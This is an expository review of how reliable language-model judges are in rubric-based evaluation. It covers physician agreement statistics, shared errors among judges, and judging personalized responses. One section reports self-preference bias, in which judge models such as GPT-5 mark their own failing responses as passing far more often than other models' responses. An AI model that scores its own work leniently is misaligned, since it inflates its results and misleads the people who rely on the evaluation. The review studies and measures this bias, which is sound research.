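This calculation is approximate because it treats every case as having two physicians, which is true of 94% of them, and assumes that all physicians say "met" equally often. Counting pairs of physicians instead of cases lowers the split rate to about 22.0% and raises the result to 0.38.

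The figure of 0.36 is also roughly the share of variance that two physicians judging the same case have in common. Differences between criteria supply 15.8 percentage points of it, so about 21 points are left for real differences between cases. That allows a fuller breakdown:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases that physicians agree on | about 21% |
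| Disagreement over particular cases | about 61% |

About three-quarters of the original remainder is disagreement, and the other quarter is real differences between cases.

The verdicts are still noisy. Part of the 0.36 agreement beyond chance arises because responses meet some criteria far more often than others, and physicians agree on which ones. That agreement doesn't help an evaluator tell which of two responses meets a given criterion. Among cases with the same criterion, agreement beyond chance is only about 0.25 (21/84).

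When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the verdicts of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the split rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. They did not estimate whether individual physicians favor particular models, which would matter more for ranking the models.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the 61% combines lasting differences of opinion with physicians' own inconsistency. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

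### When most verdicts are the same

Kappa can be close to zero even when judges almost always agree. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians per case also checked whether the criteria were sound. Both approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, and at least one flagged each of the other 65. Raw agreement was 93.7%, but kappa was near zero. Each physician flagged only about 3% of criteria, so two physicians flagging at random at that rate would also have agreed about 94% of the time.

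Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, use a statistic called Gwet's AC1 to avoid this problem. If $p_o$ is raw agreement and $\pi$ is the average share of verdicts that are "met", then

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

As verdicts become more one-sided, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises toward 1, while AC1's estimate falls toward 0. In the earlier example, the two judges agreed on 80% of verdicts and each said "met" 80% of the time. Their kappa was only 0.375, but their AC1 was (0.80 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 0.71.

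On 200 cases with 1,797 criteria, Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the AC1 statistic and found 0.81 to 0.83 between a panel of physicians and each of three model judges, and 0.87 to 0.89 between the model judges. These figures aren't comparable with the kappas of other benchmarks, because the difference between AC1 and kappa depends on how often the judges say "met". If two judges say it equally often, an AC1 of 0.82 corresponds to a kappa of 0.82 when half the verdicts are "met", but only 0.18 when 90% are.

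A judge can also have a high AC1 and still be useless. GPT-5's AC1 with the physicians was 0.768 on criteria that reward something and 0.920 on criteria that describe a fault. Faults are usually rare, and if the physicians had found them in 7% of verdicts, a judge that never found any would also have had an AC1 of about 0.92.

A kappa near zero is not always misleading. The two physicians who checked the Japanese criteria raised 68 flags on 65 criteria, so they flagged the same criterion at most three times. They agreed that most criteria were sound but hardly ever agreed on which ones were not. Hisada and colleagues take the 93.7% as confirmation that the rubrics are good, which is reasonable for the set as a whole, but the low kappa matters to anyone relying on such a review to catch faulty criteria. Publishing how often both judges said "met", both said "not met" and each said "met" alone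 would let readers calculate whichever statistic suits their purpose.

### From split verdicts to different scores

In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians' compliance scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average. Each score averages over many criteria, but the physicians' disagreements about single criteria mostly didn't cancel out.

Each rubric has about 13 criteria, and the physicians disagreed on 24.4% of verdicts, or about three per case. As a rough estimate, if every criterion had the same positive weight and each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the average gap between two physicians' scores would be about 0.11. If one physician were stricter in every disagreement on a case, the average gap would be 0.24. The observed gap is close to 0.24, which suggests that one physician often judged the whole response more strictly.

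The scoring formula can also widen the gap, because some criteria carry many points and others subtract points. Suppose a response can earn up to 50 points, and two physicians disagree on criteria worth 7, 5 and −6. If the first physician takes the more favorable view of all three, their scores differ by 18/50, or 0.36. If the second physician awards the 5 points instead, the gap falls to 8/50, or 0.16.

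The 18 models that Hisada and colleagues tested had average scores from 0.29 to 0.63, so a gap of 0.235 between two physicians' scores for one response is most of the difference between the best and worst models. If which physician scored higher varied randomly from case to case, averaging over 79 cases would shrink the gap to about 0.03. But if the same two physicians judged every case and one was consistently stricter, averaging would not remove that difference.

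### Judges that match the experts

Developers often justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. This standard is lower than it may seem. Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict, and each physician independently judges 14% of criteria wrongly. Two physicians will then disagree on 24% of criteria (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), as in the Japanese data. A perfect judge would disagree with each physician on only 14%. A judge that disagrees with each physician on 24% makes about as many mistakes as a physician does, if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

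Hisada and colleagues had a group including physicians settle disagreements between two physicians' verdicts, then compared nine configurations of model judges with the final verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B did best, with a macro F1 of 0.851, and all nine exceeded the 0.756 between the two physicians. However, the models were scored against settled verdicts, which are a steadier standard than one physician's opinion. Against the same standard, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best model, though they had an advantage because the final verdicts started from theirs.

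Training on physicians' verdicts can improve a judge. In *ClinConsensus*, a small model trained this way reached a macro F1 of 0.844 with one physician group and 0.808 with the other, on responses from models it had not seen in training. GPT-5.1, without this training, reached 0.779 and 0.738. The two physician groups averaged 0.772 with each other. A trained judge can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other because it learns what most of them would say and avoids some of the individual quirks that make them disagree.

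Model judges were also stricter than physicians in all three medical benchmarks that compared their severity. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. In *JHealthBench-L*, the scores from all nine judge configurations were lower than those from the final verdicts, by 0.05 to 0.22 on average. In *MedRealMM*, the model judges' scores were 7 to 10 points out of 100 below the physicians', though the judges were told to be strict. As with strict rubrics, a judge's strictness affects rankings mainly if it is stricter with some models than with others, for example by favoring its own output.

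Model judges sometimes change their verdicts when they judge the same item again, but this explains only a small part of their errors. Qwen3.8-27B judged the same 997 items three times, and 92% to 94% of its verdicts matched between any two runs. In a separate test, 7.3% of verdicts flipped when the model judged the same responses again on unchanged criteria. If all verdicts are equally unstable, a single run departs from the model's usual verdict about 4% of the time. The model's verdicts differ from the physicians' final ones much more often, about 15% of the time. A majority vote over several runs would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

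### Finer criteria and overall judgment

Splitting a criterion into smaller parts can make it easier to judge. An early rubric in *MedRealMM* gave 8 points for telling a patient with athlete's foot how long to continue treatment and giving advice on daily foot care. Under the benchmark's rules, a response had to do both to meet the criterion, but a judge might be tempted to give credit to a response that did only the more important half. A physician asked for the criterion to be split in two, with 5 points then given for the length of treatment and 3 for foot care.

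In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies from educational research and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they have separate criteria, are specific to the topic, and come with examples or training for the raters. They also concluded that using a rubric does not in itself make the judgments valid.

In clinical examinations, a checklist can miss what it is supposed to measure. Each candidate interviews an actor playing a patient, and an examiner scores the candidate using a checklist written for that case, a global rating of overall performance, or both. *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians received better global ratings than the other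 two groups but worse checklist scores, probably because experts need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis and so skip items that earn points.

*A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found that raters agreed about equally well with both methods. Global ratings were more consistent from one station of an examination to the next. One global scale could also be used for many tasks, whereas each task needed its own checklist.

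Rubrics for language models may have the same weakness. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians at leading Chinese hospitals wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these met only 34% of the criteria. The 11 models met 40% to 52% on the full benchmark, even though GPT-5.1, a stricter judge, graded them. The models' answers may be better, but the physicians may also have left out points they considered obvious or unnecessary, and a list of yes-or-no criteria with no penalties favors answers that mention more points.

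Penalties can correct some of this. In *MedRealMM*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors who originally answered the patients, but the doctors' replies had fewer faults and scored higher overall. Evaluators can also ask experts to rate each response as a whole before seeing the rubric. If splitting the criteria makes judges agree more but makes the scores match those ratings less closely, the rubric has probably become too fine-grained.

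## Errors that judges share

Several judges can agree on a verdict because it is correct or because they have all made the same mistake. Averaging over judges reduces random errors, which differ from judge to judge, but it preserves errors that the judges share. An evaluator can't determine from agreement statistics alone which kind of error is present.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the response meets three, so its correct score is 0.6. Five judges who make random mistakes might give it 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, which average to the correct score. Now suppose one of the unmet criteria is "States how long the rice is safe to eat", and the response says, "Most people finish theirs within a few days." That describes a habit and gives no safety limit. If all five judges mark the criterion as met and make no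 other mistakes, they all give 0.8, so their average is 0.2 too high even though they agree perfectly.

Most real panels fall between these extremes. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of an average over *n* judges has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If a single judge is typically off by 0.10 and the judges' errors are independent, the average of five judges is off by about 0.045. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five is off by 0.077, which is worse than the average of two independent judges. Adding more judges with that correlation can't bring the error below 0.071.

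### Leniency toward a model's own responses

A judge's systematic error can also favor one model, and the obvious candidate is the judge itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models from five families answer prompts and judge one another's answers, one criterion at a time. They look only at criteria that a response fails, and count how often the judge marks them as met anyway. This false-pass rate gives a measure of self-preference:

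$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own responses}}{\text{average false-pass rate on responses from unrelated models}}$$

The denominator corrects for judges that are lenient with every model, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, which the judge may also favor.

The study uses three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the code should pass. HealthBench has no program to determine the correct verdict, so Pombal and colleagues use a majority vote of five judge models.

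| Benchmark | Lowest and highest ratio | Judges significantly above 1 | GPT-5's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.98 to 1.47 | 2 of 12 | 1.47 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.83 to 20.15 | 8 of 12 | 20.15 |
| HealthBench | 0.71 to 1.54 | 6 of 12 | 1.54 |

GPT-5's ratio is the highest on IFEval, but it is based on only 32 failed criteria, and its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Its ratio on LiveCodeBench is much better supported. GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and as a judge GPT-5 marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. For unrelated models, the rate averaged 1.9%.

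GPT-5 was also the best of the 12 at programming, so its remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that any judge would find hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5.5 and 12.3, depending on the other model. Even this lower ratio may not reflect favoritism in the usual sense. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, the same misunderstanding may lead it to write faulty code and then approve it, and it might approve the same fault in another model's code.

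On HealthBench, the study also measures how self-preference affects overall scores, after subtracting each judge's average leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 too high, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high, but five of the 12 judges scored themselves too low. These figures depend on the five-model reference, in which any error that most of the five models share counts as correct.

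Pombal and colleagues tested three possible explanations:

- **Length.** On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own responses and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no clear trend. Longer responses may simply be harder to check.
- **Familiarity.** A judge might favor text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. But when they compared only the most predictable responses, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48, so familiarity does not explain all of it.
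- **Self-recognition.** On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for responses that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. On the other two benchmarks the gap was smaller. This is only a correlation, and a judge might be more likely to claim a piece of code because it looks correct.

The familiarity and self-recognition tests covered only the nine open-weight models, so they do not explain GPT-5's results.

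Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cast doubt on how much of judges' apparent preference for their own work is real. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

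Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. They excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. But individual judges differed greatly, with some favoring their own selections and others marking them down, which matters to an evaluator who uses only one judge. The task also leaves out the written text that a judge of ordinary responses might recognize as its own.

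Labels had a clearer effect. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators can avoid this effect by removing any mention of who wrote a response.

### Consensus without human agreement

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying the wording of criteria that judges disagree about makes the judges more accurate or only more alike. The five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split each rubric into separate clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses. It was given the cases that had divided the judges and the reasons the judges gave, but no human ratings.

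As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. The other four conditions were the original rubric, a published judging prompt, a single rewrite of the whole rubric, and the list of clauses with no rewriting. Han and Kim ran all six conditions on news summaries, HealthBench responses and chatbot dialogues.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges and works like kappa for any number of judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for summaries, macro F1 for HealthBench and rank correlation for dialogues, so figures can be compared only within a column.

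| Rubric | Summaries: judges | Summaries: experts | HealthBench: judges | HealthBench: physicians | Dialogues: judges | Dialogues: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Published prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Whole rubric rewritten | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
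| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between judges by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But the judges' agreement with experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. On all three datasets, judges agreed slightly less with people when disputed clauses were rewritten than when random ones were, though these differences could be due to chance.

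In an invented example of this, the clause "The summary selects the important content" could mean that the summary covers all the main points or that it leaves out minor details. The summary being judged covers every main point but includes one trivial detail. Three judges use the first reading and pass it, as the experts did, while two use the second and fail it. To resolve the split, the rewriting model adopts the second reading and changes the clause to "contains no minor details". All five judges now fail the summary, so they agree more than before, but their majority verdict no longer matches the experts' verdict.

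Han and Kim conclude that disagreement is useful for finding ambiguous clauses, but that resolving them requires human labels or the original instructions to raters. The evaluator can also ask the author of an individualized rubric which reading was intended. The results do not rule out a small benefit from the edits, especially on HealthBench, where the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the test cases. The rewriting model also came from the same family as three of the judges, which may have helped those judges interpret its wording the same way.

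In preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna also made the same mistake on a real HealthBench criterion, which a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Both judges gave "met" to a test response that contained only a question. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response should fail, so its error was in turning that conclusion into a verdict. Rewording the criterion so that "met" no longer depends on a negation might fix the problem, but checking whether these two judges agree would not reveal it.

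### Different judges, same mistakes

If judges' errors were unrelated, a varied panel would correct most of them. Pombal and colleagues tested for shared errors using criteria that all 12 models' responses had failed. The correct verdict was always "not met", so any agreement beyond chance had to come from judges making the same errors. Among the largest judges of the five families, Krippendorff's alpha on these criteria was 0.31 for IFEval and 0.15 for LiveCodeBench.

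A majority vote of five judges lowered the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5 had one of the five votes, so whenever the panel wrongly judged that the code had passed a test, at least two other judges had made the same mistake. On IFEval, voting did not significantly reduce the ratio for any model.

Judges that work differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, whereas ordinary model judges reason before they answer. The comparison used 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion that humans had also judged.

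Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, for a total of 84. On these cases, 242 of the three language models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer exactly. To estimate the rate expected by chance, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and human label. The expected rate was 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the language models repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%.

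Some of these errors may be reasonable verdicts. In the six datasets with several raters per response, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In those cases the label is the rounded average of differing opinions, and judges that agree on a nearby level may not have misread the response. But disagreement between raters cannot explain repeated errors on the other ten, where the raters agreed. On all seven datasets, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

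It is unclear why the judges share these errors. They may apply the criteria too literally, or without conventions that the human raters knew. On essays by language learners, people put 36% of ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. Shared training data could also contribute, since the Decider was trained using labels from a relative of GPT-5.6 Luna. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same written criteria to untrained people. If those people made the same mistakes, missing conventions would be the more likely cause.

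Another possible source of shared errors is the rubric's wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion alone, without the response or the conversation, predicts judges' verdicts on HealthBench and a second benchmark. Certain phrasings may push all judges toward the same verdict. The result could also arise simply because some criteria are easy and most responses meet them, which would make even perfect judges' verdicts predictable.

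The median verdict of a panel of judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the best single judge. Letting a decision model handle the cases where it was confident and passing the rest to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the confidence cutoff was chosen on the test data. This did save money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run. To make a panel more accurate, an evaluator needs judges that are right where the others are wrong, and can identify them only by using cases with trusted human verdicts.

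### What a test without human labels can detect

Human verdicts are expensive, so it helps to know how much an evaluator can learn about a judge without them. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) give a judge the same responses under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fit an extension of the two-parameter model from item response theory, in which the versions of the instructions take the place of criteria. A response has the same quality under every version, but each version has its own discrimination and a separate difficulty for every rating level. The difficulty of a rating level is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give that rating or a higher one.

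The first phase of the diagnosis needs no human labels and has two tests. The first measures how much the spread of quality among responses with the same rating changes between versions, and the judge passes if the variation is below 10%. The second measures what share of the variance in estimated quality reflects differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates, with a pass mark of 0.7. GPT-4o passed both tests on three of four criteria for news summaries but was too sensitive to wording on the fourth, coherence. All seven judges failed the second test on the understandability of dialogues, with values from 0.34 to 0.53, so none passed on every criterion.

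These tests can therefore detect a judge that reacts to trivial changes in wording or can barely tell responses apart. But in the example about rice, all five judges might pass both tests, because they would make the same mistake under every version of the instructions. When judges rated generated images in Choi and colleagues' study, between 80% and 96% of the variance counted as real differences in quality, yet the ratings had almost no correlation with people's. These judges failed the wording test, but passing it would not have brought their ratings closer to human ones.

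The second phase compares the range and distribution of estimated quality between judges and people. This comparison can miss a judge that ranks responses in exactly the reverse order, because its distribution could look the same as the human one. Choi and colleagues therefore also plot quality against human scores and report correlations for individual responses.

Their method does not yet cover self-preference or a preference for long answers. They suggest adding a standard check from educational testing, which detects items that are easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Here it would test whether a judge rates its own responses higher than equally good ones from other models, so the evaluator would still need an independent measure of quality.

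### One model as author, respondent and judge

Shared error is most likely when a single model writes the rubric, answers the prompt and judges the answer. For a prompt about cleaning grout, a model that has not learned that mixing bleach and vinegar produces a toxic gas will leave the warning out of both its rubric and its response. As the judge, it is also unlikely to catch the omission, so the response can get full marks.

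An experiment could separate these effects by varying the three roles independently. Suppose Model A's lead over Model B, averaged over many prompts, is as follows:

| | Another model judges | Model A judges |
|---|---|---|
| Another model writes the rubrics | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Model A writes the rubrics | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A's lead grows by 0.03 when A writes the rubrics and by 0.04 when it judges. When A does both, its lead grows by 0.11, which is 0.04 more than the sum of the separate increases. An evaluation in which A fills every role would show only the final lead of 0.13. A's lead of 0.02 when the other model does both jobs may also be wrong, because that model may share some of A's errors, or A may write better rubrics. Confirming the 0.02 would require rubrics and verdicts from people.

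Pombal and colleagues vary the judge and the respondent but keep the benchmarks' criteria. Chae and colleagues vary the judge, the model that made the selection, and the label, but use one rubric throughout. The GER-Eval study varies who wrote the rubric but measures only agreement between judges, not whether a rubric favors its author's responses. None of the three shows how much a model gains from writing its own rubric, or whether that gain grows when it is also the judge.

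With three models, the full experiment would need 27 scores per prompt, one for each combination of author, respondent and judge. Until someone runs it, the safest course is not to use the tested models as authors or judges.

### When a bias affects every model equally

A stable bias that is the same for every model cancels when an evaluator compares models, just as a rubric's strictness does, though the scores themselves are still wrong.

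In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench data, shared errors do not affect all models equally. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, nine of the 12 judges still scored GPT-5 too low, by 0.4 to 12.5 points. Seven judges also scored Gemma 3 4B too high. Together, these two errors reduced GPT-5's lead over Gemma, which was nearly 24 points in the reference, by 6.5 to 23.4 points, and a panel of these seven judges would preserve the error. Gemma was itself the most extreme of the seven judges, but self-preference cannot explain the other six. Weak judges may pull all scores toward the middle, which lowers the scores of the best models and raises those of the worst.

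A bias can also affect models' scores unequally even when it follows the same rule for every model. If all judges add 0.10 to responses that open with a summary, and Model A opens this way for 80% of prompts but Model B for only 30%, A's average score rises by 0.05 more than B's. This matters less when comparing two versions of one model that write in much the same way, or models that are far apart in quality.

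An evaluator can check whether a judge favors one model by having people judge a sample of responses from each model and comparing the judge's average error across models. If the judge overrates model A by 0.03 more than it overrates model B, a lead of 0.02 for A is not evidence that A is better.

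## Judging on behalf of the user

A judge can apply a written criterion using only the criterion and the response, but predicting whether a user will be satisfied also requires working out what that user wants, much of which may never have been written down. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes under 30 minutes, and a model suggests a chickpea curry. The recipe has no meat and takes 25 minutes, so anyone can check that it meets both criteria. The user may still be disappointed because they ate curry yesterday or hate cleaning a blender.

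In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) call a judgment first-person if it comes from the person whose preferences are at stake, and third-person if it comes from anyone else. Model judges are always third parties, and so are most of the people whose verdicts researchers use to check them. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment and Multi-Perspective Reasoning* (2026), a model judge and nine graduate students read a user's profile and picked the more personalized and useful of two responses. The judge matched the students' majority choice 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Because none of the students was the user, this shows only that third parties agree with each other.

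### The argument that only the user can judge

Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, present a method for scoring personalized text and justify it roughly as follows:

1. What makes a personalized response good varies from person to person.
2. So only the person who wrote the prompt can reliably judge the response.
3. Researchers usually can't bring that person back for every new study.
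4. A text that the person wrote in answer to the same prompt shows what they wanted.
5. So the practical alternative is to measure how closely a response matches that text.

The second step follows from the first only if people can't tell others what they want. Once a user has stated a criterion, someone else can often check it. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) tested this on 200 responses. Four researchers independently judged whether each response followed a stated preference, and their majority verdict agreed with a model judge's at a kappa of 0.85.

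Some stated preferences need clarifying before a judge can apply them. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes liking something without minding the alternatives from accepting nothing else. If a user says "I like Italian food", a judge needs to know which they mean before deciding whether a Thai restaurant is a bad suggestion. The user can clarify this in a sentence, and then anyone can apply the answer.

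So the argument fails when we judge whether a response meets stated criteria, but it is much stronger when we judge whether the response satisfies the user. Users can't list in advance everything that will please or annoy them, partly because their criteria change as they read responses. An outsider may still guess their reactions well, but that has to be tested.

The third premise is that asking users takes more work, because each judgment applies only to the response the user read. Testing a new model means asking again, whereas an evaluator can reuse a rubric or a reference text. Still, several of the studies below recruited real users, and one brought some of them back three days later.

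The fourth premise is the weakest, because people often want to read something quite different from what they would write. In ExPerT's own test, Salemi and colleagues told annotators to pick the response in each pair that was closest to the user's own text. On 100 pairs, the method agreed with the majority of three annotators 74% of the time, compared with 50% for ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping wording. The test therefore shows that the method measures similarity to the user's text, but gives little evidence of whether the user would be satisfied.

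### Guessing a stranger's choice

Dong and colleagues tested how well outsiders can predict a person's survey answers. They used OpinionQA, which contains Pew Research Center survey questions along with real respondents' answers and demographic details. For each of 300 items, three crowd workers read a respondent's profile and predicted which of two answers that person had given. The workers' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two workers agreed in only about 60% of cases.

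Dong and colleagues attribute much of this to sparse profiles. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is little help in predicting what they like to drink. On about 3,000 items, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when it was given only the respondent's religion, and adding the rest of the profile raised that to just 63%.

They also used PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the responses. GPT-4 was 73% accurate at identifying the response a person preferred, but it was equally accurate when told only the person's religion. In many pairs one response was simply better, so accuracy on PRISM, as on *Personalized RewardBench*, means little until it is compared with the model's accuracy when given no information about the user.

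### Asking the users themselves

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current assistant may have much more information about its user than a survey profile contains. Newer studies have given judges more information about the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people used their own ChatGPT accounts to build a profile of themselves and collect their recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, a model wrote one response with access to nine relevant entries from this record and another without. The users then chose between the two.

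A model judge that saw the question, the nine entries and both responses picked the user's choice 59.6% of the time, close to the result of always guessing the more common choice. Ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Both kinds of judge chose the response that used the personal information much more often than the users did. When the model writing the responses had ordinary instructions, users preferred that response in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. When it was told to use personal context wherever possible, they preferred the response without it by 49.3% to 34.6%. These figures may not describe everyday use, because the researchers chose questions for which the personal information changed the response most.

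A reward model trained on users' choices reached 72.8%. It compares two responses on about a dozen features, such as whether the personal details are relevant and whether the response makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers tested it only on people whose choices it had not seen in training, so its advantage over the untrained judge came from learning how people in general want a model to use personal information rather than the tastes of each individual user.

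Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found only two studies with real end users among 31 papers on personalization at a 2025 conference. In their own study, 21 computer scientists used MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports. The tool infers a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor the report, and carries out the suggestions the user approves. Each participant brought five papers and three questions of their own. The participants made 1,044 judgments about the profiles, suggestions and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of them.

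An earlier evaluation with simulated users missed nine common kinds of complaint. Participants objected, for example, that the profile overstated what they knew, that a suggestion would narrow the report too much, or that a passage was too vague to be useful. In the simulation, a model judge that saw the simulated user's papers chose personalized suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, but five real people in a pilot study liked the two kinds about equally.

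Balepur and colleagues then gave four model judges what the users had seen, along with a definition of one possible problem and six examples. The judges had to predict whether the user was satisfied in that respect. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the test had two outputs that users liked for every one they disliked. A judge that always answers "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time without detecting a single problem. Now suppose another judge detects 60% of the disliked outputs and correctly accepts 70% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

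$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.67$$

which is no better. But half of the outputs it flags would be ones that users disliked, compared with a third of all outputs, so it could still help someone decide which outputs to check. What such a judge can't do is replace the users' verdicts.

### Outsiders who stand in for the user

Other studies use human judgments as the standard, but the judges are not the users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* infers facts about 47 users from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The questions in its later stages came from a different dataset, so these users had never asked them. Three annotators recruited online decided which facts should influence the answer to each question, then compared personalized responses with generic ones.

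Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five models marked 40% to 60%. The average kappa was 0.43 between two annotators, 0.60 between two models and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. The models thus agreed with each other more than the annotators did, but used a different standard of relevance from the annotators.

The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses as no better than the generic ones. The best model judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.33 between annotators. That doesn't make the judge as good as an annotator, because its scores were compared with an average of several people's ratings, which is steadier than one person's. If three raters correlate with each other at 0.33, a judge that perfectly predicted what they had in common would correlate with their average at about 0.77.

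The users might have disagreed with all of the annotators. An annotator could see that a fact was irrelevant to most people, but not that it mattered to a particular user. The researchers acknowledge that the best judge would be the user for whom the response was personalized.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by inventing the users, so that the correct verdict follows from the design of each scenario. In one scenario, a user who wanted only online options later says that a mix of online and in-person is fine. A response that still offers only online options relies on an outdated preference. Each of the 403 scenarios has one response that uses the history appropriately and one that contains a deliberate error. The judge reads the conversation and a single response, then decides whether the response uses the history correctly, too little or too much.

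Two graduate students judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of errors detected, with the students' results averaged:

| | Students | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little personalization (36 responses) | 94.4 | 63.9 | 58.3 |
| Too much personalization (40 responses) | 56.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Wrong or outdated preference (24 responses) | 81.3 | 70.8 | 54.2 |
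| Correct responses flagged as errors (100 responses) | 5.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 |

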